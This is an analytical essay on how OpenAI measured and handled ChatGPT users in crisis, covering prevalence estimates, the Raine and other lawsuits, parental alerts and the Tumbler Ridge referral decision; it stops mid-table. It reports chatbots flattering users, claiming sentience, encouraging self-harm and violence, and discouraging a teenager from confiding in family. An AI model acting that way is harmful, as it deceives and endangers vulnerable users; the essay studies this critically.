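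None of this breaks the promise, since a company can pursue growth and still stop a bad release. The best proof that OpenAI has kept it would be a launch it held back because of a model's manner, even though the metrics looked good. None of these accounts describes such a case, but OpenAI might not announce one. Its records could show more, and in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed documents on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued that October, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

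### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but users protested so strongly that the company restored the model for paying subscribers. In late October 2025, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", and that paying adults would keep access for now.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, while outside developers could keep using it. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its fans had asked for. In internal meetings, officials also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in To Vima.

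Withdrawing GPT-4o suddenly might have hurt people who depended on it, which was a reason to go slowly. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that the model talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist who uses it feared that removing it could lead to suicides. But that was also a reason to tell the remaining users, possibly hundreds of thousands of people, about the danger while they still had access, and the January announcement did not mention it.

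## OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress

According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI was not searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychological distress in the spring of 2025, but was doing so by October. On October 27, it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, driven state), 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

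More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts OpenAI's percentages for the three groups to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The total is 2.96 million, but OpenAI notes that some users belong to more than one group. It did not publish the overlap, so the number of separate people could be from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

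| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall that clinicians found on hard cases, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
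| Automated score on hard cases, August GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts of any kind was therefore probably higher than 1.2 million.

The estimates also don't show whether the same people are counted every week. If they are, OpenAI could try to help a fairly stable group over months. If most are new each week, far more than 1.2 million people go through a crisis in a year, and the company has only hours or days to respond to each of them.

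### How a small error changes the count

A share as small as 0.15% is hard to measure. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are true cases. A classifier with 90% recall finds 1,350 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, it adds about 999 false flags, so its precision is 1,350 out of 2,349, or 57%. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, it adds about 4,993 false flags and its precision drops to 21%. A company that reported the share of users it flagged would report 0.23% in the first case and 0.63% in the second, although the true share is 0.15% in both.

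A company that knows its error rates can correct for them. Its flags consist of the true cases that the classifier caught and the other people it flagged by mistake:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the standard correction:

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In the first case that is (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), and in the second (0.634% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%). Both come to 0.15%.

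The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the company believes its false alarm rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.15%, its corrected estimate will be 0.21%. At 800 million users, that overstates the number of people in crisis by about 440,000. Reviewers would have to read a lot to measure the false alarm rate that precisely. In a sample of 10,000 users who are not in crisis, they would expect about ten false flags at a rate of 0.1%, but could easily see five or fifteen.

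Reading flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers confirm 57% of them, the company can estimate prevalence by multiplying the share of conversations flagged by 57% and dividing by recall, without needing the false alarm rate. Recall is then the weak point, because measuring it requires finding cases the classifier missed. If recall were really 60%, the true prevalence in the example would be about 0.225%, which is 50% higher than the estimate.

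OpenAI explained the trade-off between precision and recall but did not give its error rates or say whether it had applied such a correction. Its percentages are probably best read as rough estimates, which are enough for many decisions. If the true number of people showing signs of suicidal planning were a third of the estimate, it would still be 400,000 a week, and the case for testing every new model on such conversations would be just as strong. OpenAI already tested models on suicide and self-harm before release, and in October it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

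### Fewer bad replies, out of an unknown number

OpenAI also estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies in live use by 65% to 80% compared with the August 15 version, but it did not publish the starting rate. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning receives one reply a week that matters. A 65% cut would leave 42,000 undesired replies a week if the starting rate was 10%, or 4,200 if it was 1%.

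OpenAI's tests on hard cases include some baseline scores. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard only 27% of the time, while the updated model met it 92% of the time. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so part of the gain may come from teaching to the test. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement. On hard cases, the updated model still gave 48% to 61% as many undesired answers as GPT-4o. The two results are not directly comparable because they start from different models.

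The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since two people who each call half the replies undesirable at random will agree 50% of the time. But random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two models rather than create one, so it is no reason to dismiss the improvement. The agreement figures cover only judgments of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for expert judgments of whether a user is in distress, which the prevalence estimates depend on.

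### What the figures leave out

The estimates cover only what people typed in a week, so OpenAI cannot tell from them how many of the 1.2 million later got help, got worse or died, or whether ChatGPT played any part in those outcomes.

OpenAI's estimates are also hard to compare with rates in the general population. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, according to which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is far higher than OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year and includes thoughts without plans, while OpenAI's figure covers one week and counts only what people told ChatGPT. Many users who are thinking about suicide presumably never mention it to ChatGPT. A fair comparison would put the questions from a national survey to a random sample of users and adjust for age. Age matters because, as Gizmodo reported, an OpenAI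 study of ordinary use found that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages, and that study excluded minors.

A single estimate can't show a trend. Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made these problems less common. Those data would still be ambiguous, because a chatbot that handles despair well might attract more people in despair. A more informative study would follow the users whom the classifiers flag in one week and compare how many show the same signs a month later under two versions of the model. OpenAI had already followed individual accounts for months in the study it published with MIT in March 2025.

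### Did OpenAI publish enough?

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimates. They were bound to bring bad press, and the company was already fighting a wrongful death suit. It also included the 27% score and the disagreement among clinicians. Platformer, which often criticizes the company, welcomed the publication for giving outsiders some sense of the scale of the problem.

Three former federal consumer protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), object that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail, did not explain why it chose these categories and left out others such as substance abuse, and did not commit to regular updates. They also doubt that the clinicians are independent enough to prevail when their advice conflicts with making money. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, has likewise called for data over time.

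The lack of a schedule seems the most serious of these failings. OpenAI was honest in warning that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools would change. But there is a well-known fix, which is to run the old and new methods on the same week's data and publish both results. Without a series of comparable measurements, outsiders have to take the company's word that things are improving.

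Georgetown Law also proposes that companies directly notify users who received harmful, flattering replies. OpenAI's October plans included no such notice, although the company had added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A blog post about 0.15% of users does little to warn people who do not know they are among them.

The publication establishes for a court that, from October 27, 2025 at the latest, OpenAI had actual knowledge that a very large number of its users were probably in danger in any given week. It knew less about individual users, although people at the company do read some conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

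### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Much of the post concerns the lawsuits, and it gives no new estimates of how many users were in distress. ChatGPT by then had more than 900 million weekly users, so if the 0.15% rate from October had not changed, it would have meant more than 1.35 million people.

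OpenAI publishes other data every quarter. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) tracks how use is growing by age, by country and by gender, which OpenAI infers from users' names. Distress is harder to measure than adoption, and a wrong number could do more damage. But if OpenAI can estimate its users' gender every three months, it could presumably repeat its October estimates at least once a year.

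On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers, who by default get a version called ChatGPT for Teens. They use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Little can be learned from the average about that smaller group, which could include up to 20,000 of every million teenage users. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many chats end within five minutes anyway, so to find out what the reminder does, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group and compare them with teenagers who see it.

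The same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert came. Because the testers know which accounts should set off an alert, this kind of test can estimate recall, which is hard to measure from live data.

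OpenAI told Reuters that the test did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work, because linked accounts and alerts can take hours to become active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. This may be because the system contacts a parent only after it detects a pattern. That would reduce false alarms but miss a teenager who needs urgent help the first time they talk about suicide.

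ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users by then, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If those are weekly users and the share with signs of suicidal planning has not changed, 1.8 million users now show such signs.

### Other chatbots, other units

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people use them for things like emotional support, advice and companionship. In OpenAI's study of ordinary use, about 2% of messages were for therapy or companionship. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.15% of users who seemed too attached to ChatGPT, because they are shares of conversations and messages rather than users, and because asking for advice after a breakup, for example, is not a sign of dependence.

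The same chats can yield very different rates of a problem depending on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding chats that were purely role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviors that can indicate emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important judgments. They found at least one in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

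These rates do not apply to companion apps in general, because people chose whether to donate their chats. The annotators saw signs of harm in only 10.5% of the conversations, so most conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies should respond to patterns that recur and build up, not to single messages. Software could help, since openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily in at least one setup.

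### Evidence from users who came to harm

Telemetry covers everyone but stops at the edge of the chat. Two studies from 2026 started instead from people who had reported harm.

Moore and colleagues obtained complete chat logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. They drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots do and had a language model score every message from 0 to 10 on each. A message needed a 7 to be labeled with most codes, but a 9 for codes about harm, because the researchers accepted more misses in return for fewer false flags. They checked 560 labels by hand, and the model agreed with the researchers almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

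The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 80% of their messages, and in 21.2% they misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

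Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so their percentages apply only to conversations that had already gone badly wrong. Chatbots may well flatter contented users nearly as often. Messages about romance or sentience were more common in long conversations, which may be because these topics keep people chatting or because long chats drift toward them.

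The second study has no chat logs but covers people's lives in much more detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports showed delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, about a sixth mentioned the loss of a job, and four described a death by suicide.

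OpenAI's October estimates contain nothing like this. In 44.9% of the reports, the person was suspected of having a new mental illness, and only about a third mentioned an earlier one. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots merely attract people who are already ill, but it is weak because nobody verified the diagnoses and relatives may not have known the person's history. Two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for other work. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the logs used by Moore and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent and may include some of the same people.

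Researchers can't work out how common the harm is from such reports, however many they collect, because nobody knows how many people were harmed and never wrote in. Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary signal detection.

Most of the 86 reports that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025, so an investigation could start with those months. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April, that ChatGPT began to remember things across chats the same month, and that more people were using chatbots. The support group's form also opened in August, so people may simply have reported recent experiences. OpenAI could test these explanations far better than outsiders could. If it still has the conversations from that year, it could run its October classifiers on them week by week and see whether the share of users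 with signs of psychosis rose in the spring and fell in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default.

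## The Raine lawsuit and the messages that were flagged

Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit over his death that OpenAI's software recorded his decline week by week, whereas the company's October estimates cover millions of users without identifying any of them. Adam was a high school student in California who began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his ChatGPT conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26.

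The family's law firm, Edelson PC, set out the current version of the case that October in its *First Amended Complaint*. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, it says, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, whose memory feature had stored his age. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note, and that no safety system ended a conversation or notified his parents.

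The complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own records but does not explain how the lawyers got them. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run it on the chats from Adam's devices. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI was able to detect, which matters for constructive knowledge. Only OpenAI's logs can show whether the scores existed while Adam was alive.

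*News Alert* (2025), a press statement for the family's side, puts Adam's use at 300 chats a day in April, with self-harm language in 17% of them. That is about 350 chats a week with self-harm language, far more than the 20 or so flags. Either the software failed to flag most of these messages or the two counts measure different things.

### What a score of 90% means

A score of 90% is the software's confidence that a message belongs in its self-harm category, not the chance that the writer will come to harm. A message can also get a low score when the writer is in serious danger. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his mother found him, scored 0%, although he had been talking about suicide for months. The software had apparently scored the photograph without using the earlier messages.

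The complaint also states, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well software detects something rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, so software that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

OpenAI could have responded differently at each threshold. For all 377 flagged messages, it could have shown helpline details or passed the conversation to a more cautious model. For messages scoring above 50%, it could have blocked any discussion of methods for the rest of the conversation, though this would have frustrated some novelists and students. For those above 90%, it could have had a trained person read the conversation. Adam sent 23 such messages over a period of months.

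Human review would be a much bigger job across all users. If the October rate of 0.15% already applied in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, about 750,000 people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning. At five minutes per person, reading their chats would occupy about 1,600 full-time reviewers. Many strangers would be reading private conversations, but a company that the complaint says was worth $300 billion could probably afford to employ them.

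OpenAI could have reduced the work by automatically counting the flags on each account. A rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 is much more informative to a reviewer than any single score. About 80 people could have handled the reviews if OpenAI had sent them only the 5% of these accounts with the steepest rise. Reviewers can recognize that a 16-year-old needs help even though they cannot predict which users will attempt suicide.

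### From recklessness to intent

The original complaint accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died. *News Alert* describes this as a change "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but was not to "change or quit the conversation". The complaint alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky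 situations, which required the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The 2022 rule, as quoted in the complaint, covers only requests for certain kinds of content, though the complaint treats it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A flat refusal is also a poor response to someone in despair. Even the clinicians whose open letter the complaint quotes wanted ChatGPT to explain that it is not human and direct the user to people who can help. Under the February rules, the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the worst replies in the complaint appear to have broken OpenAI's rules rather than resulted from them.

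The instruction never to quit is harder to defend because OpenAI's safeguards were weaker in long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The complaint also cites test results published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when the test used single prompts, but 73.5% when it used longer dialogues.

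The family argues that the February change made Adam worse. According to *News Alert*, self-harm language appeared in 1.6% of his chats in January and 11% in March. But the same increase could have happened under the old rules if he was getting worse for other reasons.

The new theory makes internal knowledge central because punitive damages require conscious disregard of the danger at a senior level. Under strict liability for a defective design, the family does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI was careless, and for negligence, it is enough that OpenAI should have known of the danger. A score that nobody read is weak evidence of conscious disregard. The people who approved the guidelines knew what they were changing, but the family must also show that they knew the change would endanger users.

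So far the complaint offers little direct evidence of this. It alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. The allegation fits poorly with the New York Times report that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring of 2025. The complaint also quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still kill themselves. But he made the estimate months after Adam's death, and he calculated it from the worldwide number of suicides and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what was in OpenAI's data.

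The allegation about the launch of GPT-4o best fits the test for punitive damages. The family says that Altman moved the launch up to beat Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. He is an officer of the company, so proof of this would meet the test's requirement on rank. The family would still have to show that he understood the danger to users like Adam.

### OpenAI's answer

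OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, citing Adam's statements about his earlier suicidal thoughts, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested more than 100 times that he seek help from "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

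The company's other defenses are legal. It argues that Adam's use was unauthorized because its terms restricted use by people under 18 and banned use for suicide or self-harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also cites a clause limiting its liability and a statement that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk". OpenAI also claims protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what other people post. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company says the chats quoted in the original complaint "require more context", which it gave the court under seal.

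The causation argument is serious, but Adam's history does not defeat the claim by itself. The family has to show that a defect was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one, and a product can be a substantial factor in the death of someone already at risk. The sealed chats could matter a great deal to this question, since the public has seen only the passages each side chose to quote.

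The 100 referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to. They show that ChatGPT responded to Adam's distress, but they also suggest that it detected the distress repeatedly and kept giving advice that was not working. According to the complaint, it often gave no warning.

The defense based on the terms of use looks even weaker. Product liability law generally covers uses that a maker can reasonably foresee, and a company that scores messages for self-harm has plainly foreseen that people will write about it. If ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age, OpenAI also had the information it needed to enforce its age rule. Section 230 doesn't fit the case well because ChatGPT wrote the replies.

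### Design defects, warnings and the question of a product

Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains the two main theories in the case. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous even when people use it as intended. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker knew or should have known of risks it did not adequately disclose.

The family invokes both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and few parents expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their child. Under the second, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. For this test, the family points out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to block a subject. The comparison is fair for refusing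 to give instructions about suicide methods, but less so for ending a conversation, which could leave a suicidal person alone.

These strict liability claims work only if ChatGPT is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a court that treated a chatbot as a consumer product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. ChatGPT's memory and its lack of an automatic cutoff would count as design, but a single cruel or reckless sentence is harder to classify. If the California court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the family could still sue for negligence, and what OpenAI knew or should have known would matter even more.

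### The duty to warn after sale

A maker may learn of a danger only after it has sold the product. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of American law that courts may follow but do not have to, requires a warning at that point if four conditions are met:

1. The seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
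3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The first condition concerns the product, so it can be met even if no one at OpenAI noticed Adam. The company's statement that safeguards can weaken in long conversations describes such a risk, but it does not include the date OpenAI learned this. If OpenAI knew before April 2025, the condition was probably met, at least for long conversations about suicide.

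The second is much easier for OpenAI than for a ladder maker that doesn't know who owns its ladders. OpenAI could identify its account holders and pick out those who talked to ChatGPT for hours at night. It could assume they did not know about the weakness, because it had not told them. Parents were harder to reach, since OpenAI had no link between their accounts and their children's, but it could have published a general warning.

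On the third condition, OpenAI can show a user a message within seconds, but a person in crisis may not be able to act on it. If Adam really received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, another might have achieved little. His parents could have done much more with a warning, especially in the autumn, when he was still using ChatGPT mostly for schoolwork.

Writing a notice costs almost nothing, so the risk of death easily satisfies the fourth condition for a general warning. An alert about a particular child is a greater burden because it reveals a private conversation, may be wrong, and in some homes could put the child in danger.

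The Restatement is much more cautious about recalls. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government orders a recall or the seller starts one and handles it carelessly. That makes sense for cars, which are expensive to bring back. But OpenAI can change a model without retrieving anything from users, and two weeks after Adam's death it replaced a version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. Building a model that stays safe through long conversations would have taken longer, but OpenAI could probably have set a limit on conversations that kept producing self-harm flags.

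A court could deal with this by treating each update as a new sale that carries the usual duties to design safely and to warn. Adam had also paid for a monthly subscription since at least January 2025, so OpenAI arguably sold him ChatGPT again every month.

### Parental alerts and the police

OpenAI's August 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but the company soon made an exception for minors. Altman wrote in September that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

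Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the software detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and alerts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress.

The Raines' lawyers call the parental controls cosmetic. Parents have to find the feature and switch it on, and the Raines, who saw ChatGPT as a homework tool, would have had little reason to. The amended complaint also alleges that the system does not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which contradicts OpenAI's description. No alerts arrived when Common Sense Media tested the system in October 2026, which gives that allegation some support, though OpenAI disputes the test.

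The family wants the court to order OpenAI to verify ages, report children's suicidal thoughts to their parents, automatically end conversations about suicide methods and submit to quarterly audits. Mandatory reports would reach parents who never look at their settings, but they would produce many more false alarms unless OpenAI kept having a person review each report before sending it.

As with trusted contacts for adults, that review gives OpenAI actual knowledge of a particular teenager's distress. If OpenAI then sends no alert, a plaintiff can ask why.

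### The coordinated cases

The Raines' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025, other plaintiffs asked California's courts to manage eight suits against OpenAI together. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs sued over harm to themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the claims cover reinforced delusions as well as self-harm.

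OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but Matthew Raine opposed it. On February 3, 2026, a judge granted it for 12 cases, now called Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and paused them until a coordination judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Coordination means OpenAI doesn't have to argue the same points in several courts, and the plaintiffs can share the work of obtaining internal records, which they expected in their petition to run to terabytes.

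By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the ChatGPT product liability cases and had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). In a new suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on October 14, the same day eight state attorneys general sued (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

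There were 33 coordinated suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest was brought by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. They allege that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it romanticized death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. Unlike Adam, Mathias died after OpenAI introduced parental alerts and retrained its models on such conversations, so his case may test whether those changes were enough.

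OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on that argument or set a trial date, and no internal OpenAI documents from the proceeding appear to have become public. Such documents may emerge first in the federal suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, which a judge refused to pause in April. According to Courthouse News, that suit alleges that ChatGPT drew Soelberg into a world of conspiracies and attempts on his life.

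## The Tumbler Ridge account and the decision not to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI employees read what a ChatGPT user in British Columbia had written about scenarios of gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the north of the province. Because employees had read the messages, the dispute is over how much danger they had to see before calling the police, not over whether a company knows what its software records.

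### From the ban to the shooting

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the June decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its test for a referral. But Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

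On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Police told reporters that about 25 others were injured (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attacker's name became public. It then discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave the police that account too.

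Banning a user who may be dangerous is an odd compromise between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI took the messages seriously enough to ban the user, but it told nobody who could check on her. It also lost track of her, because she continued on another account that its reviewers did not know was hers.

### The old test and the new one

O'Leary's letter refers to imminent planning, while a company statement reported by The Logic refers to a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm to others. These are different tests, because a person can be dangerous without having chosen a place or date. A reviewer who looks for a plan may miss someone who is moving toward violence.

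The word "imminent" is a problem in both versions. Even a reviewer who knew in June that the attack would come the following February could have concluded that it was not imminent. The test makes sense if the point of calling the police is to stop an attack that is about to happen, but much less sense for early evidence about someone whom police, doctors or relatives might have months to help.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so that a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. This assurance is hard to weigh, because anybody would refer that account in hindsight. It would be more useful to know how many other accounts from June 2025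 would also meet the new criteria.

The date of the change matters too. The letter says that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. If the looser criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have reviewed its recent bans and found this one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister soon asked for a similar review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. The date could also matter at trial, because the US federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from proving negligence with safety measures that a defendant took after the injury, but not with measures it took before.

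OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current process. Classifiers and other software flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A small number of cases then get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This keeps the old wording, so OpenAI seems to have changed how its staff apply the test more than the test itself.

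OpenAI has also added responses that stop short of calling the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. The alert is more promising because it reaches someone who can intervene, though only in families that have linked their accounts.

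### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose that software flags 10,000 accounts a year for violence and that ten of these people will go on to attack someone. Reviewers rank the accounts by how dangerous they seem, and the company decides how far down the list to report. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Accounts reported | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | False reports |
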